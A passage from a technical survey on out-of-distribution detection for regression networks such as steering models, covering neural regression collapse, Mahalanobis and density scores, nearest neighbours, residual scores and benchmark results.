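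This argument applies to the distance to an arbitrary training example, but not to the distance to the nearest one. If the nearest training example is 5 units away, there are none within 5 units, so the input can't be in a densely populated region at that scale. The argument therefore rules out the ratio and careless choices of reference point, but not plain nearest-neighbour distance. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, repeat that the distance-based score applies only to classification, without further argument.

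The worry about crowding still has some merit. Straight-road images may be packed closely together while hairpins are sparse, so a gap of 0.5 could be unusual among straight roads and normal among hairpins. The ratio's denominator gave a scale for the gap, but only relative to other classes. One could instead treat every training example as its own class. Then x_a would be the nearest training example, x_b would be the nearest neighbour of x_a, and the ratio would compare the new input's gap with the local spacing. That score is reasonable for a steering network, but it no longer relates to boundaries.

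Weiss and colleagues also list weaknesses that a nearest-neighbour distance would share. Choosing a different layer of the same network can lower the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.82, and the method must compare each new input with the whole training set. In their own experiments on handwritten digits, the scores were so sensitive to randomness in training that two networks trained the same way could give noticeably different results.

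### Neural regression collapse

The argument so far takes the features as given, but training for regression shapes them in a way that affects every distance. In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) looked for an equivalent of classifiers' neural collapse in networks that predict n numbers at once. They found one, which they call neural regression collapse and define by three conditions, NRC1 to NRC3.

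NRC1 concerns the features alone. Scale each training feature vector to length 1, and find the n directions that capture the most variance in the features. Then measure how much of each vector lies outside the subspace that these directions span:

NRC1 = average over training inputs of ‖h̃ᵢ − projection of h̃ᵢ onto the subspace‖²

h̃ᵢ is the scaled vector. Each term is the squared sine of the angle between this vector and the subspace, so 0 means the vector lies in the subspace and 1 means it is perpendicular to the subspace. The average approaches 0 under collapse. With one target, n is 1 and the subspace is a line.

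NRC2 uses the same formula, but with the subspace spanned by the output layer's weight vectors. If NRC2 also approaches 0, the features vary only in directions that change the output.

NRC3 describes the weights. Let W be the matrix with one row of output weights per target, and let Σ_Y be the covariance matrix of the targets. Apart from overall scale, WWᵀ approaches

Σ_Y^(1/2) − γ^(1/2) I

for some constant γ between zero and the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_Y, where I is the identity matrix. This fixes the relative lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them. If two targets are uncorrelated, for example, their weight vectors become perpendicular. With a single target, WWᵀ is just one number and the condition holds trivially, so only NRC1 and NRC2 say anything about a network that predicts the steering angle alone.

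Andriopoulos and colleagues found collapse on all six datasets they tested. Three came from simulated robots (a swimmer, a two-jointed arm and a one-legged hopper), where small networks predicted two or three joint torques. One was UTKFace, with about 25,000 photographs of faces and the person's age as the target. The other two used 600,000 images from the driving simulator CARLA, and a ResNet with 512 features in its last layer predicted either speed alone or speed and steering together. In every case, after a short period of training, the first n directions had substantial variance and the rest had very little or none. None of the six datasets has steering as its only target. But the mathematical explanation doesn't depend on what the target represents, so a steering-only network should behave much like the one that predicts speed.

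### Why training produces a line

The explanation starts with weight decay, a common addition to the training loss that penalises large parameters. To analyse its effect, Andriopoulos and colleagues used a simplified model in which training can place each feature vector anywhere it likes. For M training examples and one target, the loss is

(1/2M) · sum of (w·hᵢ + b − yᵢ)² + (λ_H/2M) · sum of ‖hᵢ‖² + (λ_W/2) · ‖w‖²

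The first term is the prediction error. The other two penalise long feature vectors and large output weights, with strengths λ_H and λ_W. Split any feature vector into a part along w and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part has no effect on the prediction, but it makes the vector longer and so increases the penalty. The best solution sets it to zero. What remains is

hᵢ = k · (yᵢ − ȳ) · e

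where e is a unit vector in the direction of w, ȳ is the mean target and k is a constant. All the features lie on one line, and the position of each depends only on its target. (If the product of the two penalties exceeds the variance of the targets, the solution is even simpler. All features and weights become zero, and the network predicts the mean for everything.)

With no penalties, the perpendicular parts don't affect the loss and can take any value, so infinitely many solutions are equally good, and in most of them the features don't collapse. The experiments roughly match this. Without weight decay, the features collapsed only slightly or not at all, and a small amount of weight decay was enough to make them collapse. Andriopoulos and colleagues attribute the slight collapse to gradient descent, the standard training method, which tends to find solutions with small parameters even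 without weight decay.

In this idealised model the Mahalanobis distance to the overall mean is easy to work out. The mean feature vector is zero and the variance along the line is k²σ², where σ² is the variance of the targets. For a training image,

D² = k²(yᵢ − ȳ)² / (k²σ²) = (yᵢ − ȳ)² / σ²

The distance therefore measures only how sharp the turn is. The 44° turn still scores 16. The reflection's score of 9 would have come from a direction that no longer varies.

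### How close ordinary networks come

In *Test-time Adaptation for Regression by Subspace Alignment*, Adachi, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2024) counted the dimensions that the features of ordinary regressors occupy. They wanted to adapt trained networks to new conditions, not to study collapse, and the standard method for classifiers kept failing. Each network in the table predicts one number.

| Target | Features in the layer | Features that vary at all | Dimensions the features span |
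|---|---|---|---|
| Digit in a house number | 2,048 | 353 | 14 |
| Age from a photograph | 2,048 | 2,041 | 76 |
| Head angle (average of several networks) | 2,048 | 713 | 34.5 |
| House price by area | 100 | 45 | 40 |

None of these is a line. But the count includes every direction with any measurable variance, whereas NRC1 depends on how much of the features lies outside the main direction. A network's features can vary almost entirely along one line and only slightly in 75 other directions. Many of the 2,048 features are constant because they were negative for every training image and the network replaces negative activations with zero.

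It isn't clear how far a typical steering network collapses. In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, Rangamani and Unal (2026) trained a ResNet to predict speed and steering in CARLA with several strengths of weight decay. At 0.005, the collapse was strong and extended over several layers. At 0.0005 and below it was not, even though those networks also had low training and test errors. Hu and colleagues trained their steering network with a weight decay of 0.0001. Their network and optimiser were different, so the comparison is loose, but it gives some reason to doubt that every steering network's features end up on a line. However, collapse can also occur with little or no weight decay. In later experiments, reported in *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2025) produced it under those conditions with dropout (randomly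 switching off features during training) and by adding layers.

### A nearly singular covariance matrix

The Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction, and after collapse nearly all of those variances are tiny. Suppose the features have variance 1 along the line and 0.0001 in some direction perpendicular to it. An input that deviates by 0.05 in that direction adds 0.05²/0.0001 = 25 to its squared distance, more than the 44° turn's angle adds to its own. If the variance is exactly zero, the covariance matrix has no inverse and the distance is undefined.

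Adachi and colleagues ran into this problem. Their first method compared the mean and variance of each feature before and after a change in conditions, dividing by the variance. It diverged on the house-number and house-price networks. It worked once they restricted it to the directions in which the training features vary, but became unstable again on the house-number network when they included 400 or more directions.

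This sensitivity may be useful. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the low-variance directions contributed most to detecting OOD inputs in a classifier. The same could hold for a regressor, where an image whose features fall even slightly off the line might be OOD. But estimates of tiny variances are unreliable, and a simulation by Maciejewski and colleagues showed how this can give new in-distribution inputs large distances too. The distance alone can't distinguish these inputs from OOD ones.

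The usual fixes for low-variance directions also remove the signal in them. Adding 0.01 to every variance cuts the contribution of the stray 0.05 from 25 to 0.25, but cuts that of the sharp turn only from 16 to 15.8. Leaving out the low-variance directions reduces the stray input's contribution to zero. Either way, the score again measures mostly the angle.

### OOD inputs that land on the line

A more basic problem arises when an unfamiliar image produces features on the line. If a picture of a kitchen gets the same feature vector as an ordinary road with a 5° bend, any distance or density computed from that layer will be the same for both images and can't be used to distinguish them.

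Collapsed classifiers also have this problem, but less severely, because an OOD input will often fall in the gaps between classes. A collapsed regressor has no such gaps within the range of its training targets. For example, the features of a straight road lie halfway between those of a left bend and those of a right bend.

Whether OOD inputs really land on the line is a separate matter, since NRC1 and NRC2 describe only the training data. The deeper layers offer a clue. Rangamani and Unal measured collapse at every layer, using four conditions:

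- Little of the variance in the layer's features lies outside the main t directions, where t is the number of targets.
- The features in those directions line up with the targets.
- The main input directions of the next layer's weights line up with the features.
- A linear function of the features predicts the targets about as well as the whole network does.

They found that all four tend to hold at the same time in the layers near the output. This was true of the CARLA network for speed and steering, an age-prediction network and several small networks for robot control. They describe a collapsed layer as containing only information about the target. The weights matter most here, because a layer whose weight matrix responds to a single input direction maps every input to a line, familiar or not, apart from the effect of the activation function that follows. An image may look unusual at the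 first collapsed layer, but each later layer removes a little more of what made it unusual.

This suggests taking the features from a layer before the collapse begins, which may be more than one layer before the last. Networks with less weight decay may avoid the problem, since Rangamani and Unal found that their features can collapse even when their weights do not. An OOD input is then more likely to leave the line and stay off it.

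Some evidence shows that distances respond to unfamiliar inputs in regression networks. When Adachi and colleagues applied their trained networks to images from changed conditions, the features didn't fit neatly into the subspace of the training features, and adaptation had to move them back. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark of OOD detectors for networks that predict the properties of materials, covers 264 combinations of data and conditions. For its representative density-based detector, the AUROC rose by about 0.23 for every tenfold increase in the ratio of the error on OOD inputs to the error on familiar ones. Among the 153 combinations in which the network did worse on the OOD data, the rise was 0.31. The relation is loose, since this ratio explained less than a quarter of the variation in AUROC, but there would be no relation if all OOD inputs landed among the familiar ones.

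### Over-compression

Features can collapse to fewer dimensions than there are targets. In a 2025 study, Andriopoulos and colleagues measured the features' intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe a position among them. A wire in a room has an intrinsic dimension of 1 even if it is curved. They estimated intrinsic dimension by comparing the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a wire, the second neighbour is often much farther away than the first, whereas in a space with many dimensions the two distances are usually similar.

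In strongly collapsed networks, the features had a lower intrinsic dimension than the targets. For a simulated running cheetah robot, the targets are six joint torques with an intrinsic dimension of 5.27, while the features of one collapsed network had an intrinsic dimension of 3.6. For the swimmer and the hopper, some networks mapped their features onto a single curve that visibly bent within the subspace. The mean of such a curve can lie off the curve, so there may be no data near the overall mean.

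Over-compressed networks also had consistently high test errors, because features with fewer dimensions than the targets can't produce all the combinations of targets that occur. Rangamani and Unal associate collapse with good generalisation, but their evidence is a small gap between training and test errors, which can occur even when both errors are large.

For a network that predicts only a steering angle, over-compression is a minor concern. A single continuous target has an intrinsic dimension of 1, so features that vary continuously with it must have a dimension of at least 1. Over-compression matters more for networks with several outputs. In the simplified model, a strong enough penalty removes the targets with the least variance first, and the network predicts their mean for every input. In the CARLA data, speed runs from 0 to 85 with a variance of about 209, while steering runs from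 −1 to 1 with a variance of about 0.16, so steering disappears first unless the targets are rescaled. A distance computed on the remaining features would then measure how unusual the speed is and hardly respond to the steering.

### Should a rare sharp turn get a high score?

The case against a single mean holds only if 16 is the wrong score for a valid 44° turn. That score is arguably right, because sharp turns are rare in most driving data, so the network has had few chances to learn them and its predictions there should be trusted less. If the sharpest turns were filtered out of the training data, as they were in the data of Hu and colleagues, a 44° turn is new to the network and an alarm would be correct.

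This is a fair defence of high scores for rare turns, but it doesn't quite justify using the distance to the mean, which depends on how far out a turn is rather than how many similar turns the network has seen. Two made-up training sets of 100,000 frames, both with a mean of 0° and a standard deviation of 11°, show the difference. In the first, the angles follow a Gaussian, and only about 6 frames lie beyond 44° to either side. In the second, 95% of the frames come from nearly straight roads, with a standard deviation of 5°, and 5% come from winding roads, with a standard deviation of 44°, so about 1,600 frames lie beyond 44°. A 44° turn scores 16 in both cases, even though the first set has almost no turns that sharp and the second has many.

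Filtering the data can also change the score without changing the sharp turns the network was trained on. Discarding 70% of the frames between −5° and 5° from the set with the winding roads, as Hu and colleagues did with their own data, raises the standard deviation to 14.7°. This lowers the score of the 44° turn from 16 to 9, although the set still contains the same 1,600 sharp turns.

High scores for a rare turn and for a strange image also call for different responses. A car might slow down for a turn that was rare in its network's training data, but it may need to hand over control if the camera image makes no sense. Splitting D² into a part for the prediction and a part Q for everything else distinguishes the two cases. In the two-direction example, the sharp turn scores 16 on the prediction part and 0 on Q, while the reflection scores 0 on the prediction part and 9 on Q. A detector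 could use Q alone and judge separately how rare the predicted angle is. However, as a network collapses, its last layer retains less information for Q to measure.

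## Can distance be measured to the training data as a whole?

A detector needs no classes if it compares a new feature vector with the training features as a whole. It can estimate the feature-space density, which is how common similar vectors are in the training data, or measure the distance to the closest training examples. The methods differ mainly in what shape they assume the training data has and how much of the data they have to store.

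### One Gaussian on features learned without labels

The simplest method assumes that all the training features form a single Gaussian cloud and scores an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the mean. If the features come from the steering network itself, this distance partly measures how sharp the turn is. *Scene Novelty Prediction from Unsupervised Discriminative Feature Learning* (Ranjbar, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by taking the features from a separate network that never receives a steering angle.

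This network, a small ResNet, learns from images alone by treating every training image as a class of its own. If v is the feature vector of an image and vᵢ is that of training image i, the probability that the image belongs to class i is

P(i | v) = exp(vᵢ·v / τ) / sum over all training images j of exp(vⱼ·v / τ)

where τ is a constant that sets how strongly the probability favours the most similar images. Training raises the probability of each image's own class. Images that look alike are hard to tell apart, so they end up with similar feature vectors. The method then computes the mean and covariance of all the training vectors and scores a new image by its squared Mahalanobis distance.

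Each vector has 256 features, so the fitted Gaussian has 256 means and 32,896 distinct variances and covariances, regardless of the number of training images. Computing a distance takes about 66,000 multiplications, which is negligible compared with the computation needed to run a second network on every frame.

For their driving test, Ranjbar and colleagues trained the network on 11,000 clear daytime frames from BDD100k, a collection of driving images from the United States. They then measured the distance to the training data for other clear daytime frames, about 24,000 daytime frames with cloud, rain, fog or snow, about 28,000 night frames, and KITTI, a dataset from the German city of Karlsruhe recorded mostly in clear daylight. The night frames were furthest away, followed by the frames with worse weather and then KITTI. The groups are well separated in the histograms, but the paper gives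 no AUROC for driving scenes. An autoencoder, which compresses an image and tries to rebuild it, did much worse because its rebuilding error barely differed between the groups, even between day and night.

The order suggests that the distance responds more to light and weather than to place, since a German city measured as closer to the training data than an American street in the rain. Whether this is useful depends on which change harms steering more, but Ranjbar and colleagues did not test a steering network.

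They did compare the distance with the errors of SegNet, a network that labels every pixel as road, car, sky and so on. SegNet was trained on 729 clear daytime images and tested on 100 more, along with 115 night images. The night images had larger distances and larger errors, with a lot of scatter. This is weak evidence that the distance tracks error, because two groups that differ in both quantities produce such a pattern even if the quantities are unrelated within each group. Average brightness also differs between day and night, so it might have tracked the errors as well as the distance did.

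Unfamiliar content was harder to detect than unfamiliar lighting. In another test, the network was trained on one CIFAR-10 class and had to distinguish it from the other nine. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 depending on the class, and was higher than that of eight other methods on six of the ten classes.

### A mixture of a few Gaussians

Driving data may form several clusters, for instance by weather or type of road. A Gaussian mixture describes them with a weighted sum of K Gaussians:

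p(h) = sum over k of π_k · N(h; μ_k, Σ_k)

Here π_k is the share of the data in component k, and N is the Gaussian density with that component's mean and covariance. The score is −log p(h), so rare feature vectors get high scores. The fitting algorithm finds the components from the features alone, and these components replace the classes used in classification. With K = 1, the score is half the squared Mahalanobis distance to the overall mean, plus a constant.

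Pleiss and colleagues proposed a mixture with few components in 2019, specifically for regression. Lu and Ishwaran (2025), in *General OOD Detection via Model-aware and Subspace-aware Variable Priority*, tested a version with one or two components on the last hidden layer of small regression networks. The same approach has reached driving. *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (2023)<br>

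 fits a mixture to the features of a network that predicts trajectories in traffic, and the 2023 paper likewise scores a scene by its negative log density.

Unlike the distance to a single mean, a density depends on how many similar examples there are. The distance to the mean gave a 44° turn a score of 16 in both made-up training sets, although one contained about 6 turns beyond 44° and the other about 1,600. A mixture fitted to the angles gives the turn a score of 11.3 in the first set and 8.2 in the second, so the turn counts as more familiar in the set with more examples like it. Some versions lose this advantage. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026), which monitors a model that controls a robot from images and written instructions, uses the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest component, so a component with 1% of the data counts as much as one with 99%.

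The main difficulty is the number of parameters. With 512 features, each component has 131,840 means, variances and covariances, which must be estimated from only that component's share of the data. Users therefore often reduce the number of features first with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions of largest variance. *Act, Think or Abstain* keeps 64 directions and treats the rest as noise.

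Reducing the features with PCA before fitting a mixture is risky for OOD detection. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that a classifier's low-variance directions, which PCA discards, were the best at separating house numbers from familiar images. In a collapsed steering network, the first direction can hold more than 95% of the variance, and it encodes the angle. A mixture fitted to the PCA-reduced features then measures only how common the predicted angle is.

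### Kernel density and surprise adequacy

Kernel density estimation avoids choosing a number of clusters by placing a small Gaussian bump on every training example and averaging the bumps:

f(h) = (1/N) · sum over i of K_H(h − hᵢ)

K_H is the bump, and the bandwidth matrix H sets its width in each direction. Kim and colleagues define likelihood-based surprise adequacy as −log f(h). This score assumes only that the density changes little over the width of a bump, but computing it for one input requires a calculation for every training example.

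With too many neurons, the densities become too small for a computer to represent accurately. Kim and colleagues therefore used one layer at a time and dropped neurons whose variance was below 0.00001. This filter does not help with regression collapse, because every neuron may still vary with the angle while nearly all combinations of neurons stay constant. For DAVE-2 they used an early convolutional layer, which should come well before any layer that collapses.

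Kim and colleagues applied the surprise score to two steering networks, a public version of DAVE-2 and a network called Chauffeur, which also has a memory for earlier frames. Both were trained on about 101,000 images that the online school Udacity released for a competition. The experiment measured how varied a set of test images is, and did not test how accurately the score detects OOD inputs. Kim and colleagues divided the range of scores, up to a chosen maximum, into 1,000 equal buckets. A test set's coverage is the share of buckets that contain at least one of its images.

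The experiment began with 5,614 ordinary test images and added 700 synthetic images at each step. A program made the synthetic images by altering ordinary ones until similarly trained networks disagreed about them. The table gives the coverage after each step and the mean squared steering error on the images added in that step.

| Images | DAVE-2 coverage | Error on these images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 30% | 0.09 |
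| Added: one black rectangle | 42% | 0.42 |
| Added: several black rectangles | 42% | 0.10 |
| Added: changed lighting | 76% | 0.38 |

Coverage cannot fall when images are added, and Kim and colleagues did not check how much it would rise with 700 more ordinary images. Even so, the last step filled 340 new buckets, so at least 340 of the 700 lighting images had scores unlike those of any earlier image. The images with several rectangles filled no new buckets, and the network's error on them was also close to normal. This fits the idea that error rises with surprise, but the comparison covers only three kinds of image, and the single-rectangle images may already have filled the buckets that the images with several rectangles would have filled.

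For Chauffeur, coverage rose from 49% to 58% after three additions of 1,000 images with random changes such as rotation, blurring and altered brightness. The Chauffeur images with higher scores were also harder for a person to make out.

Kim and colleagues also retrained DAVE-2 with 100 synthetic images, chosen either from the lowest quarter of surprise scores or from wider ranges. The choice of range made almost no difference, and the error on the synthetic images fell to between 0.054 and 0.060 in every case. The full range never gave the best result for DAVE-2, but it was best in 13 of 20 comparisons for the classifiers in the same study.

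### Distance to the nearest training examples

Instead of averaging over all the training data, a detector can use only the k examples whose features are closest to the new input's. The score, which Sun and colleagues introduced for deep networks in 2022 and which Lu and Ishwaran apply to regression, is

S(x) = (1/k) · sum over the k nearest examples j of ‖h(x) − h(xⱼ)‖

This requires no clusters, bandwidth or covariance matrix, but it assumes that a given distance means the same in every direction and in every part of feature space.

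The detector has to store the training features and search them for every new frame. For 100,000 training frames with 512 features each, storage takes about 200 megabytes, and a plain search takes about 51 million multiplications per new frame. Storing features for 72 hours of driving at 30 frames per second, about as much as Nvidia had collected for DAVE-2, would take about 16 gigabytes. A mixture with four components takes about a million multiplications per new frame with the same number of features, regardless of the size of the training set.

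Successive video frames are often nearly identical, which makes it easy to reduce the number of training examples to compare against. Weiss and colleagues point out that if two training examples lie within a distance ε of each other, removing one can raise the distance from any other input to its nearest example by at most ε. Removing near-duplicates therefore hardly affects a nearest-neighbour score with k = 1. It would distort a kernel density estimate, which depends on how many examples lie in each region, so they recommend a random sample for that method. In their tests on handwritten digits, samples gave similar results to the full training set.

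Near-duplicates also affect the choice of k. With k = 50, all the neighbours of a new image may come from one short clip, because 50 frames at 30 frames per second cover less than two seconds of driving. A low score then means only that something similar happened once in the training data. *Act, Think or Abstain* uses k = 1 to keep the score sensitive to subtle anomalies that averaging might hide.

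Straight-line distance can miss anomalies when features have collapsed. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) describes this problem in classifiers, where most of the length of a feature vector lies in a few main directions, so an anomaly in the remaining directions is too small to affect the distance much. The same effect appears in the earlier example of an image that strays by 0.05 from the line of a collapsed steering network. The features had a standard deviation of 1 along the line and 0.01 in the stray direction. With 100,000 Gaussian training examples and k = 50, such an image of a nearly straight road is about 0.03 from its neighbours on average. A valid turn 3.5 standard deviations out along the line is about 0.13 from its neighbours, because turns that sharp are rare. Straight-line distance therefore ranks the valid turn as more anomalous, whereas the squared Mahalanobis distance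 ranks the stray image higher, at 25 against about 12.

### Histograms of single neurons

Neuron activation coverage examines each neuron separately, which reduces the problem to one dimension at a time. It records how often each neuron takes each range of values on familiar data, and counts a new input as unfamiliar if many neurons take values that were rare in that data. Liu and colleagues developed the method for classifiers, and *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation* (Franke, Förster and colleagues, 2026) extends it to regression.

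The values are not the raw activations. For neuron i with activation zᵢ, the method computes a state

sᵢ = σ(zᵢ · ∂L/∂zᵢ)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and the derivative measures how strongly the neuron affects a quantity L. In a classifier, L is the divergence between the predicted class probabilities and a uniform distribution. A regressor has no class probabilities. Franke and colleagues reason that uniform probabilities are also the average output when all classes are equally common, so they replace L by the Mahalanobis distance between the prediction and the mean prediction on familiar data.

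For a steering network with one output, this distance is |ŷ − m|/s, with m and s the mean and standard deviation of the predictions. In the last hidden layer, where neuron i has output weight wᵢ, the state works out as

sᵢ = σ(± zᵢwᵢ / s)

with a plus sign if the prediction is above the mean and a minus sign if it is below. The state therefore reflects how much the neuron contributes to moving the prediction away from the mean. A neuron whose output weight is zero always has a state of 0.5, so nothing unusual in its activation can affect the score.

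A histogram κᵢ of the states on familiar data gives each neuron a recognition score:

Φᵢ = min(κᵢ(sᵢ), r) / r

The constant r is a cap, so any state that is common enough counts as fully familiar. The method averages Φ over the neurons in each layer, sums these averages across layers, and takes the inverse as the uncertainty. Each input needs one forward and one backward pass, and the histograms take little memory.

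Measuring each neuron separately can't detect unusual combinations of values. In the two-feature example that introduced the Mahalanobis distance, images A and B each had features two standard deviations from the mean, and only the combination made B unusual, so separate histograms of the two features can't distinguish B from A.

Franke and colleagues tested neuron activation coverage with small networks on ten tabular datasets, such as wine quality and concrete strength. They compared it with an ensemble of ten networks and with dropout at test time, which runs the same network ten times with random neurons switched off. Both use the spread of the ten predictions as the uncertainty. They created OOD inputs by adding noise that moved every input variable up by about four standard deviations, and then measured how strongly each method's uncertainty correlated with whether an input was OOD.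 Neuron activation coverage had the highest correlation on six of the ten datasets.

This is an easy test. With ten independent input variables, such a shift would raise the average squared Mahalanobis distance of the raw inputs from 10 to more than 170, so a single Gaussian with no neural network should detect it almost perfectly. Franke and colleagues also had the advantage of tuning their method's settings on synthetic OOD inputs, which would be hard to do for the unknown conditions a car will meet.

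The uncertainty score was a poor guide to the size of errors on familiar data. Its correlation with the squared error was the lowest of the three methods on seven of the ten datasets. Franke and colleagues see this as a strength, because it suggests that the score responds to unfamiliarity and not to noise in the targets. But it also means that a low score gives little reason to trust a predicted steering angle on a familiar road.

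### Distance from the feature subspace

Regression collapse suggests a different score. If the training features lie close to a line or a low-dimensional subspace, any vector outside it is suspicious. Let P be a matrix whose columns are the main directions of the training features, found by PCA, and μ the mean. The residual is the part of a feature vector that these directions can't reproduce:

R(x) = ‖(h(x) − μ) − PPᵀ(h(x) − μ)‖

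The detector needs little memory, since it stores only μ and a few directions. The score doesn't divide by tiny variances, so it avoids the instability of the Mahalanobis distance in a collapsed network. In the example with the stray image, the residual is 0.05 for that image and typically about 0.01 for a valid turn of any sharpness, so the stray image ranks as more unusual than the turn.

NeCo, a related score for classifiers that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier include in their comparison, is the ratio ‖Pᵀh‖/‖h‖. It is close to 1 for a vector inside the subspace and close to 0 for one perpendicular to it, regardless of the vector's length. Other recent residual scores rely on classes. *CORE* (2026) computes the average residual of each class and checks whether a new input's residual points in the same direction as that of its predicted class. The alignment was clearly stronger for familiar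 images than for OOD images in two transformers, but only slightly stronger in convolutional networks. To use CORE, a steering network would need a substitute for the class averages.

Such a score could be useful in a car. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* reports that camera noise shows up mainly in the residual directions, and suggests using its residual score to monitor camera health. Combining the residual score with a score from the main directions gave the best results. On ImageNet, the best weight for the residual score was mostly between 0.5 and 0.7, and performance dropped at lower and higher weights.

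When a network has several targets, the common rule of keeping enough directions in P to cover 95% of the variance can leave out a target. In the simplified model of regression collapse, with uncorrelated targets, the features' variance for each target is proportional to the target's standard deviation minus a constant. In the CARLA data, the standard deviation is about 14.5 for speed and 0.4 for steering. Steering then accounts for less than 3% of the feature variance, so the 95% rule would leave it out of the subspace, and every sharp turn would have a large residual. Rescaling the targets before training or keeping one direction per target avoids this.

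### A gap in the middle of the target range

These scores can behave very differently with the made-up training set that contains only bends of around 20° to the left and right. Suppose the set has 100,000 frames and the network's features have collapsed onto a line, with positions measured in degrees. A good detector should give a straight road, at 0°, a much higher score than a 20° bend.

| Score | 20° bend | Straight road |
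|---|---|---|
| Squared distance to the single mean | 1 | 0 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians, −log density | 2.3 | 51.6 |
| Kernel density, one feature, −log density | 2.7 | 26.8 |
| Kernel density, 50 features, the angle's part | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Average distance to the 50 nearest examples | 0.001 | 13 |
| Residual outside the line | 0 | 0 |

The mixture works because it has one component for each group of bends. With only one component it would behave like the single mean.

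The kernel density finds the gap easily with one feature but almost misses it with 50, because of the bandwidth. Kim and colleagues set the bandwidth with Scott's rule, which makes each bump's standard deviation N^(−1/(d+4)) times that of the data, where N is the number of examples and d the number of features. For 100,000 examples and one feature, the factor is 0.1, so each bump is 2° wide. For 50 features, the factor is 0.81, so each bump is about 16° wide along the line, and the bumps on the left and right bends overlap and fill the gap. In many dimensions, a kernel density with this bandwidth is therefore little more than a blurred version of the single Gaussian. The 50-feature row assumes that the other 49 features are unrelated to the angle.

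Nearest neighbours handle the gap best, but scaling each feature vector to length 1 beforehand can spoil the result. Many implementations do this because it helps classifiers whose features vary too much in length. In the simplified model of collapse, however, the line passes through the origin, and features differ only in their position along it. Scaling moves all right bends to one point and all left bends to the opposite point. A road that curves by 1°, well inside the gap, therefore lands on one of these two points and gets a score of 0.

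For the neuron histograms, the outcome depends on bin width. If 50 neurons contribute equally to the prediction, each has a state of about 0.505 for a 20° bend in either direction and exactly 0.5 for a prediction just beside the mean. With 100 bins, both values fall into the same bin, so the method treats the straight road as familiar. With 1,000 bins, they fall into different bins, and the method detects the gap.

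The residual score misses the gap regardless of tuning, because the straight road lies on the line. Detecting the gap would require combining the score with a density along the line, which is easy to estimate in one dimension.

### Tests on regression networks

The largest test of these scores on regression networks is discouraging. *MOOD*, the materials benchmark, compares 15 detectors by holding back one kind of material at a time, such as oxides or crystals with a cubic structure, and checking whether each detector flags it as new. The AUROCs below are averages over all 264 combinations of property, network and held-back material.

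| Score | Mean AUROC | Combinations above 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 0.513 | 8.5% |
| Kernel density | 0.518 | 10.2% |
| 20 nearest neighbours | 0.512 | 10.4% |
| Similarity to the most similar example | 0.531 | 13.5% |
| Residual | 0.509 | 8.5% |
| Classifier trained on OOD examples | 0.543 | 16.4% |

A criterion that balances fit against complexity chose the number of components in the mixture, up to 128, so a shortage of clusters can't explain the mixture's result. The residual score used the 95% rule. The best of the 15 detectors measured the angle between the new feature vector and the most similar training vector, and it was also close to chance.

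The classifier in the last row checks whether the features contain information that could separate the two groups. It can't be used as a detector because it learns from labelled examples of the OOD materials. For refractive index and shear modulus, it averaged 0.60 and came close to 1 in some combinations, so the features contained information that the detectors missed. For the other three properties, it stayed at chance. The crystals in those tests often differed substantially in chemical composition, so the inputs contained the difference but the networks had discarded it by the last hidden layer.

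These results may understate how useful distance would be for driving. In 111 of the 264 combinations, the network was no less accurate on the held-back materials, so failing to flag them would have done little harm. Night or fog may also change a camera image more than a new kind of crystal changes the input to these networks.

Lu and Ishwaran obtained better results for some of the same scores. They trained small networks on 61 public regression datasets and created OOD inputs by altering only the 10% of variables most useful for prediction. When they pushed these variables towards extreme values, the Mahalanobis distance on the raw inputs had the best average rank, and nearest neighbours in the network's features came second. The first place means little, because the test used a Mahalanobis distance to decide which altered inputs counted as OOD. On five sets of gene data with more variables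 than patients, the covariance matrix of the raw inputs had no inverse, so this distance could not be computed. Mixtures and nearest neighbours were generally best there, apart from Lu and Ishwaran's own method, which uses a random forest (many decision trees) to find training examples similar in the variables that matter. In their simulation, scores based only on how far the prediction lies from the mean target ranked near the bottom.

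The two studies' results probably differ because they tested different kinds of change. A network has to respond to the variables it uses for its prediction, so altering them is likely to move its features. Lu and Ishwaran argue that altering these variables is also the right test, because a detector should look for changes that threaten the prediction and ignore changes in irrelevant variables. Flagging irrelevant changes would only cause false alarms.

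For a steering network, this argument favours using its own features over those of a separate network like the one Ranjbar and colleagues trained. An unfamiliar style of building beside the road, for example, may not affect the correct angle. But the argument assumes that we know which parts of the input are irrelevant, and training only shows which parts were irrelevant on familiar roads. A steering network trained without snow may not have learned features that respond to it, even though snow can hide the lane markings the network depends on.

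## Can the target value take the place of the class label?

The steering angle paired with each training image can partly replace a class label, either sorted into bins or as a continuous value that shifts the centre used to measure distance.

### Turning regression into classification

*Regression as Classification* (2022) describes the usual method, which is to divide the range of the target into bins, replace each training target with the bin whose midpoint is nearest, and train a classifier on the new labels. The trained network then has class probabilities and class centres like any other classifier.

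*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark of OOD detectors, includes a small trial on a network that estimates people's ages. The network's output has the same form as a classifier's, so three simple detectors ran on it without changes. On each OOD dataset, at least one of the three beat chance by 10% or more. This is a weak result, because a user would not know in advance which detector to use.

Burruss, Ramakrishna and Dubey (2021), in *Deep-RBF Networks for Anomaly Detection in Automotive Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied binning to steering. They divided the range from −30° to 30° into ten bins of 6° and replaced the fully connected layers of DAVE-2 with a layer of radial basis functions, which measure distances to learned points. Each bin k has a prototype p_k, and the layer computes

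φ_k(x) = ‖h(x) − p_k‖²

The network steers according to the bin with the nearest prototype. For a training image in bin y, the loss is

φ_y + sum over all other bins j of log(1 + exp(λ − φ_j))

where λ is a positive constant. The φ_y term pulls the image's features towards its own prototype. The sum pushes them away from the other prototypes until the squared distances are well above λ.

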